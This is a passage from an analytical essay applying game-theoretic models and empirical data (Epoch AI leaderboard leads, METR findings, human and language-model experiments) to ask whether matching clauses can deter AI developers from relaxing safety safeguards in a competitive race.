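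Faster detection lowers the trust a firm needs to stop first, but raises the trust needed for an agreement to stop together. A firm that stops first benefits because its rival will notice and follow sooner. But a firm that has agreed to stop at a set time has a new temptation to continue until it confirms that the other has stopped, since it loses less by waiting when confirmation comes faster.

The table applies their formulas to the same example, with odds of 0.09 that the rival is rational, or about an 8% chance. Values are again per unit of current profit.

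| Average delay | Stop at the agreed time | Wait for confirmation | Stop first | Race forever | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 | Rational firms may stop together or race forever |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 | Every firm races forever |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 | Stopping first pays; endless racing between rational firms has a probability of at most 90% |

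With an average delay of 4, waiting for confirmation is worth less than keeping the agreement. Cutting the delay to 1 makes waiting the better choice, so the agreement collapses, but news still arrives too slowly to make stopping first worthwhile. At 0.5, stopping first becomes barely worthwhile. This restores restraint only weakly, since the bound on endless racing is 90% at that delay and still 30% with instant detection. At this level of trust, restraint is impossible for average delays between roughly 0.6 and 2.3.

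Some AI executives have expressed the preferences behind this problem. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and answered "I think so". Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve. Anthropic's commitment to delay once all its competitors have strong safeguards is close to waiting for confirmation.

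One possible solution is for a firm to commit visibly to caution. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down in response. That company would in effect be stopping first, and its rivals would have to see and believe the commitment.

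The two papers by Fudenberg and Koh support different conclusions about transparency. In their model, learning sooner that a rival has sped up never makes pacing harder to sustain before a race, but once a race is under way, learning sooner that a rival has stopped can undermine an agreement to stop together. Monitoring that detects both changes equally quickly could therefore help deter a race and still make one harder to end, at least if the developers distrust each other and the monitoring is only moderately fast.

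### Two firms, an agreed risk and no final winner

Both models have only two firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives. This gives little reason to expect that restraint would be easier with more firms, though it doesn't show how the critical lag would change.

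Both models also assume that the firms know how the risk depends on capability and agree about it. AI developers disagree, and in the worked case that could matter more than any delay. Suppose A believes the disaster rate is 0.9 and B believes it is 0.4. B then expects to do better if both race than if both pace themselves, so A cannot deter B by threatening to race, even with instant detection. A would do better to persuade B that the risk is higher than B thinks.

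How long the danger lasts is also uncertain. In *Racing to Ruin*, it ends when the firms stop. In their conclusion, Fudenberg and Koh consider a danger that instead stays at the level it had reached. Firms would then have a reason to stop only if going further increased the danger, so even a severe risk would not hold them back if it were constant. A higher background risk would prolong the race, because the firms would have less of a future to protect.

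Finally, neither race has a point at which one firm wins outright. B's secret lead in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lasts, but it does not grow after A responds, and A can keep competing until a disaster ends both firms' profits. The model by Abraham and colleagues for RAND, by contrast, includes an advantage for whoever finishes first. If B could secure such an advantage outright during its hidden months, A would respond too late for its threat to race to deter B.

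## What if the race ends before the response arrives?

If whoever is ahead when a race ends takes most of the reward, a response after that achieves nothing. Abraham and colleagues built their model around such a finish, the arrival of AGI, which they treat as a one-time event that exactly one of two countries will bring about.

### A race with one winner

The countries' choice between a baseline and an accelerated pace resembles two companies' choice to restrain or relax, because acceleration takes resources away from reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first gets payoff A, and the other gets a smaller payoff, B, from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability x, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country also imposes an expected harm of c on both, whoever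 wins, from misuse, loss of control over the AI, or conflict between great powers.

Suppose A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%. Winning is worth 60 more than coming second, so the extra 20 percentage points are worth 12. In general, the gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is more than c, and a coordination game (here a stag hunt) if it is less.

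| A country's expected payoff | c = 5 | c = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| It accelerates alone | 77 | 67 |
| Both keep the baseline pace | 70 | 70 |
| Both accelerate | 65 | 55 |
| It keeps the baseline pace alone | 53 | 43 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

Against a cautious rival, a country that accelerates gets 77 if c = 5 and 67 if c = 15, compared with 70 if it stays cautious. If its rival accelerates, the country gains 12 by accelerating too, for either value of c, because it already bears the shared cost and its own acceleration doesn't increase that cost.

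### A finish that could come in any round

In the repeated version, the race continues after each round with probability p. Until it ends, the countries collect interim payoffs from the AI they already have. In the earlier notation for developers, let the payoffs per round be R = 2 if both restrain, P = 1 if both accelerate, and T = 4 for a country that accelerates alone. When AGI arrives, the countries get the payoffs in the table above.

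Abraham and colleagues then consider a grim trigger that takes effect one round after either country accelerates. After some rearranging, their condition for restraint to last is:

c + (R − P)p/(1 − p) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(T − P)

The left side is what a country loses if both countries race from now on instead of restraining. The right side is what it gains by starting one round before its rival. With c = 5 and p = 0.5, the loss is 6 and the gain is 7.5, so restraint fails. With p = 0.8, the loss is 9 and the gain is 4.8, so restraint holds. Restraint starts to hold at about p = 0.61.

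This condition assumes that the response always comes after one round. A real response could take many rounds, and the race might end first. If each quarter carries a 10% chance of ending the race, a response that takes a year comes too late 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). Extending the condition to longer lags shows how much of this risk deterrence can bear. Restraint lasts if the chance that the race ends before the response is no more than:

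[c + (R − P)p/(1 − p)] / [(0.5 − x)(A − B) + (T − P)p/(1 − p)]

If the race has a 10% chance of ending each quarter and c = 5, this limit is 36%, so a one-year lag is just short enough. The table shows the same calculation for the earlier estimates that AI developers would take one, ten or 23 months to respond.

| Chance the race ends each quarter | Too late after 1 month | Too late after 10 months | Too late after 23 months | Longest lag that deters |
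|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 16% | 33% | 25 months |
| 10% | 3% | 30% | 55% | 13 months |
| 20% | 7% | 52% | 82% | 6 months |

The last column depends on invented payoffs, but the three before it depend only on timing. A response that takes ten months would probably arrive before the race ended if developers expected the race to last for years, but it would arrive too late about half the time if they expected the race to last little more than a year.

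Two simplifications in the model make matching look better than it should. First, acceleration changes who is likely to win but not when the race ends. If one country's acceleration raised the quarterly chance of the race ending from 10% to 15%, a one-year response would come too late 48% of the time. Second, the odds of winning depend only on each country's pace in the round when AGI arrives, so a country that accelerated for a year keeps no advantage once its rival matches its pace.

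### Why copying fails in a short race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which progress accumulates over a fixed number of steps. An unsafe developer moves faster than a safe one, by 50% in the main example. In each round the developers share a market benefit of 4 in proportion to their speed, and a safe developer pays 1 for its precautions. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000. A developer that is always unsafe has some probability of a setback that wipes out its earnings. Outsiders may also catch it in any round, and it then loses that round's benefit.

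The analysis follows a population of 100 players who tend to imitate whoever is doing better. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, meaning they start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. This strategy, known in game theory as tit for tat, is the one most like a matching clause.

Which strategy spreads depends on the length of the race. The prize is worth 100 a step in a race of 100 steps, far more than the market benefit, but only 0.01 a step in a race of a million steps, where it hardly matters. With a setback risk of 60%, unsafe players take over in short races, while safe and conditionally safe players prevail in long ones.

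For short races, Han and colleagues derive two thresholds for the risk of a setback. Developers as a group do better when all are safe if the risk is above 1 − 1/s, where s is the speed of an unsafe developer relative to a safe one. But safe behaviour spreads only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%, and between them unsafe behaviour spreads even though it leaves everyone worse off. More competitors widen this range, because it takes only one unsafe developer to win the prize.

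Adding conditionally safe players to a short race does not change either threshold. A conditional player falls half a step behind in the first round, when it is safe and its rival isn't. It then copies the rival's speed, so the gap never closes, and the unsafe player wins the prize just as it would against a player that never responded. The copying costs the unsafe player only some market income, which is negligible compared with the prize.

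Conditional players make a difference in long races, where Han and colleagues report that the threat of others turning unsafe confines unsafe behaviour to lower levels of risk. With their payoffs, if nobody outside catches unsafe developers, players who are always safe tend to displace unsafe ones only when the setback risk is above 64%, while conditional players do so above 25%. The 25% figure is somewhat generous to conditional players because the payoff formula applies no setback risk to them once they have switched to unsafe development. If it did, their threshold would be 50%, still below 64%.

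A population of 100 imitators only loosely models a few AI companies that plan ahead, but the reason copying fails in a short race does not depend on imitation. If the prize goes to whoever is ahead, even a response that begins well before the finish can be too late.

### What people did in a race with a prize

Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a game of this kind in the experiment described earlier on firms' willingness to race. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and told each to act as a company competing for technological supremacy. The winner received 100 units, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. A winning or tied player who suffered a setback lost everything earned in the game.

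In a single round, a player earned 2.4 for being unsafe alone, 2 if both players were unsafe, 1 if both were safe and 0.6 for being safe alone. Two unsafe players earned more than two safe ones, which makes the round a Deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The setback at the end gave players a reason to be safe. The table gives expected totals for a race of average length, nine rounds, between players who never change their behaviour.

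| Maximum setback risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe player | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

In the 60% and 90% groups, the choice between always playing Safe and always playing Unsafe is a stag hunt. Yet players in those groups chose Unsafe in 56% of decisions after the first round, compared with 64% in the 10% group. Even that small difference is hard to interpret, because the researchers added the 10% group later and recruited it from a different mix of countries. South Africans made up 67 of its 97 players, against 24 of 105 in the 60% group.

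A winner-takes-all finish may explain some of this. A player can exploit an opponent who is always safe by being unsafe in just one of the nine rounds. That player wins by half a step and, even in the 60% group, has only a 7% risk of a setback, so the expected total is about 103 instead of 59. Copying helps against this tactic, because an opponent who answers with one unsafe move draws level if the leader has already gone back to safe development. If the leader keeps developing unsafely, the copier stays half a step behind until the end.

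In their theoretical analysis of the game, Fernández Domingos and Han find that when the maximum risk is 90%, starting safe and then copying is the only stable strategy of the four they consider. But this strategy doesn't work by deterrence. Against a player who is always unsafe, the copier comes second and keeps about 17 units, while the winner usually suffers the setback and averages about 12. Coming second is a good result only because the setback doesn't affect the loser, whereas an AI disaster might.

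The paper's title says that falling behind drives unsafe development, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that players reacted to their opponent's last move. In one of the two fullest statistical models, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead, if both players had been safe in the previous round. In the other model, which left out players' first moves, the effect was a little smaller and could have been due to chance.

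### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and compared 60 sequences of play from each model with those of 340 people. Over the first five rounds, people were unsafe 56% of the time on average. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models.

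Deterrence by matching requires a player to take its rival's moves into account, and the models differed greatly on this too. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next move from five facts about the race. The opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano. These associations do not show why a model chose as it did.

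In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither shows the steady rise that Han's model might suggest, although adding players also changed the payoffs and the prompts.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate audit, Pham and colleagues found that one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Telling models to be more or less willing to take risks changed their rate of unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points. Pham and colleagues call the findings exploratory, and the results are better evidence about how prompts affect models than about how AI companies would behave.

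### Does shared danger make a clause unnecessary?

A developer that wins by cutting safeguards may gain very little. If it can't control what it has built, or has provoked a war, coming first is not much of a prize. A developer that understands this has no reason to race against a careful rival, even if the rival would never notice. The response lag then stops mattering, and so does the clause. (Fudenberg and Koh's upper threshold for the disaster rate works in the same way.)

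The danger does not have to be overwhelming for this to hold. In the example from Abraham and colleagues, c only has to exceed 12, because accelerating improves the odds of winning by just 20 percentage points. Suppose a disaster would cost each country 70, the average value of AGI to the two of them. A 17% chance of disaster is then enough to make the game a stag hunt, even if neither country is altruistic. If a disaster would be ten times as bad, a 2% chance is enough.

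Two changes to the model could strengthen the argument. Abraham and colleagues assume that a second accelerating country adds no danger, and suggest relaxing this in later work. If each accelerating country instead added its own cost of 15, a country facing an accelerating rival would get 43 by restraining and 40 by accelerating too. Restraint would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the bad equilibrium of the stag hunt would disappear. They also assume that AGI arrives whatever the countries do. If joint restraint meant that nobody built it, a country that raced alone would be risking the status quo for a chance at the whole prize. At a 5% chance of disaster, racing alone would be a bad bet if disaster were more than 19 times as bad as winning was good.

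All of this depends on what each country believes c to be, since nobody has measured it. The model gives both the same estimate. Suppose instead that one puts c at 15 and the other at 5. The second will accelerate even if it is certain that the first won't. The first, expecting this, does better by accelerating too. One country with a low estimate is therefore enough to start a race that the other considers disastrous, and a developer that is very confident in its own methods could easily have such an estimate.

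Hostility between the players also raises the level of danger needed to remove the dilemma. An earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), which Abraham and colleagues describe as foundational, examined how teams' capabilities, enmity and uncertainty about information affect the safety precautions they choose. The later model can represent enmity as a lower payoff for coming second. If a country regarded its rival's victory as a catastrophe worth −100 instead of 40, its gain from accelerating alone would rise from 12 to 40, and c would have to exceed 40 to remove the dilemma.

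Interim profits can also outweigh the danger. With c = 15, accelerating alone is a mistake if only AGI is at stake. But suppose a country also earns 4 a round by accelerating alone, instead of 2 by restraining, and its rival never responds. At p = 0.8, accelerating until AGI arrives is then worth 83, compared with 78 for restraining, because in a long race the profits start well before any disaster. Without a response, the shared danger deters acceleration only when p is below 0.6. If the rival responded one round later, restraining would be the better choice at any value of p.

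Even when both countries agree that c is 15 and there are no interim profits, a country that restrains while its rival accelerates gets 43 instead of 55. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if the country thinks its rival is at least 80% likely to restrain. If both have matching clauses, the cautious country can speed up after the lag, so it suffers that loss only if the race ends first. The confidence it needs then falls to 0.8 times the chance that the race ends first. With a one-year lag, the response has a 34% chance of coming too late, so the required confidence is about 28%.

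A clause is therefore still useful when shared danger has removed the temptation to race, because it makes trust less risky. It can also deter the sceptic who puts c at 5, as long as the chance of the race ending before the response arrives is no more than 5/12, or about 42%, again ignoring interim profits.

### How likely is a decisive finish?

A decisive advantage is a lead so large that rivals can no longer compete with the leader or resist it. Abraham and colleagues do not assume that AGI would give its developer a lead quite this large, since the runner-up still benefits from adopting it. How much a country gains by accelerating alone depends heavily on what second place is worth. In their example, the gain would be 20 if second place were worth nothing, but only 4 if it were worth 80 instead of 40, and a shared cost of 5 would then be enough to remove the dilemma.

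Second place may well be worth a good deal. Abraham and colleagues note that a lagging developer might benefit from the leader's work, and that China may be focusing more on spreading and adopting AI than on building the most advanced models. Han and colleagues expect AGI to require solutions to several problems on different time scales, which would mean several races and probably several winners. Recent competition also doesn't look like a race with a single finish. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out within three weeks of each other, and neither release shut the other company out. A lead of a few weeks would be decisive only if the leader could use it to stop its rivals or to keep widening the gap.

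A single decisive finish in the near future therefore seems unlikely, though past releases are weak evidence about a system that could do all of a company's research. Deterrence can still work if the chance of such a finish is small. If that chance is 2% a quarter, the race would end before a ten-month response arrived only 7% of the time. But developers act on their own expectations. One that believes the finish is a year away will discount a threat to respond in ten months, even if it is wrong about the date.

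The model also holds the chance of a finish constant, though that chance would probably rise as AI improved. Restraint that was stable at p = 0.8 would then break down as p fell towards 0.5. Developers who foresaw this would have less to lose by relaxing their safeguards earlier, because the joint restraint they would forfeit was about to end anyway. This is a particular problem for Anthropic's commitments to delay, which apply only above a high capability threshold. If there is a decisive finish, those commitments would take effect close to it, when a rival that relaxed its safeguards would have the best chance of winning before anyone responded.

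## Does a capability lead survive the match?

Relaxing safeguards first can benefit a developer even in a race with no single finish. If B relaxes first, it keeps the models, code and research results from the months it was ahead after A matches its policy. If these continue to give B an advantage over A, A has to respond sooner to deter B.

How much sooner depends on what happens to the lead after the match. The lead could fade as A learns B's methods, stay the same, or grow because B's better models speed up B's research.

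### Adding the lead to the deadline

The condition needs two more quantities. Let a be the amount that each year of head start adds to B's yearly payoff, so that after a lag of L years B earns P + aL instead of P. Let k be the yearly rate at which this advantage then grows, or shrinks if k is negative. The advantage grows at rate k while B discounts it at rate ρ, so at the moment of the match it is worth aL/(ρ − k), as long as k is below ρ. Relaxing then does not pay if:

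(T − R)(e^(ρL) − 1)/ρ + aL/(ρ − k) ≤ (R − P)/ρ

The first term is B's gain during the lag, valued at the date of the match. The second is the surviving lead, and the right-hand side is what B loses from joint relaxation. Without the second term, this condition is equivalent to the original one for the critical lag.

The table uses the original numbers (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and ρ = 0.5) and sets a at 2, so a one-year head start would raise B's payoff after the match from 1 to 3. All of these numbers are illustrative.

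| What happens to the lead | k | Critical lag |
|---|---|---|
| It disappears at the match | – | 2.2 years |
| It fades by 63% a year | −1 | 17 months |
| It persists | 0 | 9 months |
| It grows by 49% a year | 0.4 | 10 weeks |
| It grows by 63% a year | 0.49 | 1 week |

If the lead persists, only the one-month response is fast enough among the earlier estimates of one, ten and 23 months, though the ten-month response misses the deadline by less than a month.

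Once k reaches 0.5, the lead grows at least as fast as B discounts it, so its total value has no limit and no lag above zero is safe. A real lead would presumably stop growing at some point, so a short lag would be safe. If the lead grew at k = 0.5 for five years and then held steady, A would have about three months to respond. If it grew at k = 1 for three years and then held steady, A would have about six weeks.

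A surviving lead also changes how patience affects deterrence. In the original condition, halving ρ doubles the deadline. If the lead persists, the deadline cannot exceed one year however patient B is, because after a one-year lag B earns 3 a year under joint relaxation, the same as under restraint. If the lead compounds, patience can make B harder to deter, because a more patient developer puts more weight on the distant years, when the lead is largest. At k = 0.4, the deadline is five months if ρ = 1, ten weeks if ρ = 0.5, and zero once ρ falls to 0.4.

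### Does the follower give up or catch up?

Economic models of patent races, in which the first firm to finish an invention wins the only prize, give reasons to expect both lasting leads and short ones. Fudenberg and Koh cite a 1983 paper by Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole, and work by Christopher Harris and John Vickers from 1985 and 1987.

Suppose B needs ten more months of work and A needs eleven, both can work equally fast, and each sees the other's progress. B can match any increase in A's speed, so A can expect to pay for months of research and win nothing. A does better to drop out now, so a one-month head start is enough for B to win the race and finish at leisure. Economists call this preemption.

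Preemption would completely undermine a matching clause, because A's threat is to compete. If B's lead discouraged A and A left the frontier, B would go on earning at least T instead of the lower payoff A had threatened.

The 1983 paper also shows that a small head start no longer guarantees preemption if the follower can leapfrog, or move ahead of the leader before the leader reacts. This can happen if firms see each other's work only after a delay, or if the invention takes several stages and a lucky breakthrough can put the follower in front. Both conditions seem to hold for AI developers, so the secrecy that lets B build a lead might also let A close it. In Harris and Vickers's 1987 model of a race with uncertain progress, however, the leader tends to work harder than the follower, so a lead would widen on average even if the follower stayed in the race.

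AI developers have less reason to be discouraged than firms racing for a patent, since a developer in second place can still make money. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's proportional gain from improving its own technology is at least as large when its rival is further ahead, so a follower keeps its motive to advance. They do not test this assumption, but so far it fits the largest AI developers better than preemption does. Google and Anthropic kept building frontier models during long periods when OpenAI had the best one.

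### How long leads have lasted

The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, according to an analysis announced in July in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The 17 other models that took the lead between then and June 2026 held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for as long as 100 days.

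Companies have held the lead for longer than individual models, because the next model to lead often came from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 led for a combined 194 days. Three more OpenAI models led one after another from 10 June to 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place. OpenAI regained it 23 days later and still held it in June 2026.

But its closest rivals were less than six months behind during these runs. The table shows, based on Epoch AI's scores, how long another company took to release a model that matched or beat each leader's score.

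| Leading model | Release | First match by another company | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 days |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 days |

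The last five delays have a median of 70 days. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then came within 0.3 points of OpenAI's next leader, GPT-5.5 Pro, after 47 days. Many of these score differences are smaller than the index's margin of error, so the true delays could easily be several weeks longer or shorter.

New methods have also spread quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model (one that works through a problem in steps before answering), in December 2024, three months after the smaller o1-mini. Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a point of o1's score 69 days after o1's release. A follower can apparently learn a good deal from seeing that a method works.

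Developers further from the frontier have stayed behind for longer. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January 2026. The four-month figure may understate the gap, because Epoch AI compares 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

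Catching up with an older leading model can take much less training compute than the leader used. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, almost equalled GPT-5's score eight and a half months after GPT-5 appeared. Epoch AI estimates that it used about a seventh of GPT-5's training compute, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

But by the time a follower reached a leader's old score, the leader had usually reached a higher one. The Chinese developers have been matching leaders' old scores for more than three years without taking the lead. At k = −1, a six-month lead would shrink to about two months within a year, and none of these records shows anything like that. They look more like leads that persist, with k close to zero.

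### When AI speeds up AI research

A developer's capability lead can grow even if its rival's lag in months stays constant. Suppose A follows the same path as B, three months behind. At 14 index points a year, roughly the frontier's pace from o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro, B leads by 3.5 points. If the pace doubles, B leads by 7 points, although A is still three months behind. The pace has already risen once in recent years, and Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

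After an 11-week investigation, METR found a more recent acceleration inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

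If B's lead became 1.9 times as valuable over one year and then held steady, the critical lag would fall from nine months to six. If the pace rose by the same factor every year, k would be 0.64, and no lag would be safe unless the growth stopped. If it stopped after three years and the lead then held steady, the critical lag would be about three months. METR's figure compares only two periods, so it is evidence of one increase, not of a yearly rate. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR does think the pace could increase further by default.

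Anthropic has also measured how much of its research Claude does. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported in September that the share of work Claude "leads" rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely alone.

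The index's method leaves room for doubt because Claude was in effect grading its own contribution. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks, and separate instances of Claude rated the degree of automation. The share of tasks Claude leads is also a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. If Claude led a quarter of the work and made that quarter instantaneous, while the rest took as long as before, research would go only about a third faster.

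Whether a lead compounds depends on whether better AI can keep raising the speed of AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate what it would take for AI progress to go on accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. They multiply three effects:

- A 1% increase in research effort raises the efficiency of algorithms by about 1%, once the research has had time to take effect.
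- A 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's index.
- Each extra index point raises research productivity by some percentage, which is the least certain of the three.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if each additional point of capability score raises engineers' productivity by more than roughly 15%. To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

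METR's newer figures bring the estimate closer to the threshold. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scores 19 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the internal model is at least as good as Claude Fable 5, a twelvefold gain works out to at most 14% a point. The gain since Mythos 5 might exceed 15% a point, but only if the internal model scores less than about five points higher. The productivity figures come from informal polls and interviews, and an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish.

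The 15% threshold also separates leads that fade from leads that compound. If two firms have the same staff and computing power but one has slightly better algorithms, the leader has better AI to help with its research but has also used up more of the easy improvements. Below the threshold, the second effect is stronger, so the follower improves faster in percentage terms and the gap narrows, while above it the gap widens. If doubling research effort doubles the rate of improvement, the gap grows at a rate of roughly k = 1.1(6.5x − 1), where x is the productivity gain per index point and 1.1 is the yearly growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

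| Productivity gain per index point | k | Critical lag |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | −0.46 | 14 months |
| 14% | −0.10 | 10 months |
| 15% | About 0 | 9 months |
| 20% | 0.33 | Just under 4 months |

This is only a rough extension of their model, and it assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. It suggests that an algorithmic lead would still fade at present, though perhaps slowly, and that a fairly small improvement in AI's usefulness to researchers could make the lead compound.

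The acceleration that METR found could have occurred below the threshold, because companies have been putting more resources into AI-assisted research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. An acceleration that relies on such increases is not self-sustaining, but it could still widen B's lead if B had the better models first and gave them more computing power.

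Bottlenecks could limit that growth. METR saw no evidence of significant ones at Anthropic, but Cunningham and colleagues think growth spurts are likely, with AI improving some parts of the work until the other parts hold back progress. Suppose training depends on two processes that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and no improvement to that process alone can more than double overall efficiency. Computing power could also limit growth. In an extreme version of their model, better algorithms add nothing once they have outpaced a firm's training compute, so two firms with similar compute would end up equally capable, whichever started first.

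Revenue might work against this levelling, because more capable models earn more money to spend on chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening at individual firms. B would keep any chips it had bought with its extra income from the lag. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that small differences in skill between developers could become large differences in capability if progress accelerated, although they list this as a possible consequence and do not model competing firms.

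### A lead over a rival that held back

Epoch AI's index covers models that outsiders can test, which may not be the ones that matter most for a compounding lead. METR attributed Anthropic's recent acceleration to unreleased models, and Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up development inside a company. If B used its best model only for its own research, its lead could grow for months without any change at the top of the index.

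A would also find this kind of lead harder to copy. Followers learned to build reasoning models after they had been able to use one, but they cannot use a rival's internal research system. Anthropic removed the details of what was driving its acceleration from METR's public report. McCandlish cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster," as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Withholding these details may be right for safety, but if B did the same after relaxing its safeguards, A would have to rediscover B's methods.

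Another limitation of the 23- to 103-day delays is that all of these companies were racing. If A had been exercising restraint, it would have done less work on its own next model, and how far it fell behind B would depend on how much restraint had slowed it. The table assumes that A takes ten months to respond, that the resulting lead persists, and that each year of actual lead is worth 2 to B.

| How much restraint slows A | B's lead after ten months | Critical lag |
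|---|---|---|
| By 20% | 2 months | 20 months |
| By half | 5 months | 14 months |
| Completely (a pause) | 10 months | 9 months |

If progress falls in proportion to compute, the first row may be roughly right for a safeguard like OpenAI's new monitoring, which takes about 20% of the company's compute. B's lead would then not exceed those that companies have matched since 2025, and a ten-month response would come early enough. Even if this smaller lead compounded at k = 0.4, A would have nine months. The lead in the second row is longer than any a leading rival has had to make up since GPT-4, and in the third row A responds too late. On these numbers, a developer that needs ten months to respond could deter a rival from dropping an ordinary safeguard but not from breaking a joint pause.

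## Can early deployment lock in customers or make a release irreversible?

Even after A has a model as good as B's, it may fail to win back the customers who went to B in the meantime. They may have built B's model into their software or trained their staff to use it. B would then keep earning extra after losing its technical lead. This deployment lock-in shortens A's deadline in the same way as a surviving capability lead, by an amount that depends on how quickly the lock-in fades.

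### How a head start can tip a market

A product has network effects when it becomes more useful as more people use it. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) shows how these effects can let a small early advantage decide a market permanently. In his model, customers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two technologies. Customers differ in which they prefer, but each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

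Suppose half of all customers value A's product at $20 more than B's, the other half value B's at $20 more than A's, and each existing customer adds $1 to a product's value. Customers who prefer A will still choose it until B is 21 customers ahead. From then on, every new customer chooses B, even though half of them would prefer A if both products had the same number of customers.

If A and B start selling together and five customers arrive each week, the lead moves back and forth, and it takes an average of 88 weeks for either to get 21 customers ahead. If B sells alone, it is 21 customers ahead in the fifth week. Selling alone for even two weeks raises B's chance of eventually taking the whole market from 50% to 74%. But if each customer added only 10 cents of value, B would need to sell alone for 40 weeks to be sure of winning.

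AI models seem closer to the 10-cent case, because someone who asks a chatbot for help gains little from other people using the same one. Technical standards could create a stronger network effect, but so far rivals have shared them. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to other software, in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it four months later.

Usage data could also help one company dominate a market if more users led to a better model, which then attracted more users. But Anthropic overtook OpenAI in sales in 2026, even though ChatGPT had far more users than Claude throughout 2025. Both companies also exclude business customers' data from training by default, so the customers who pay most contribute less to improving the models.

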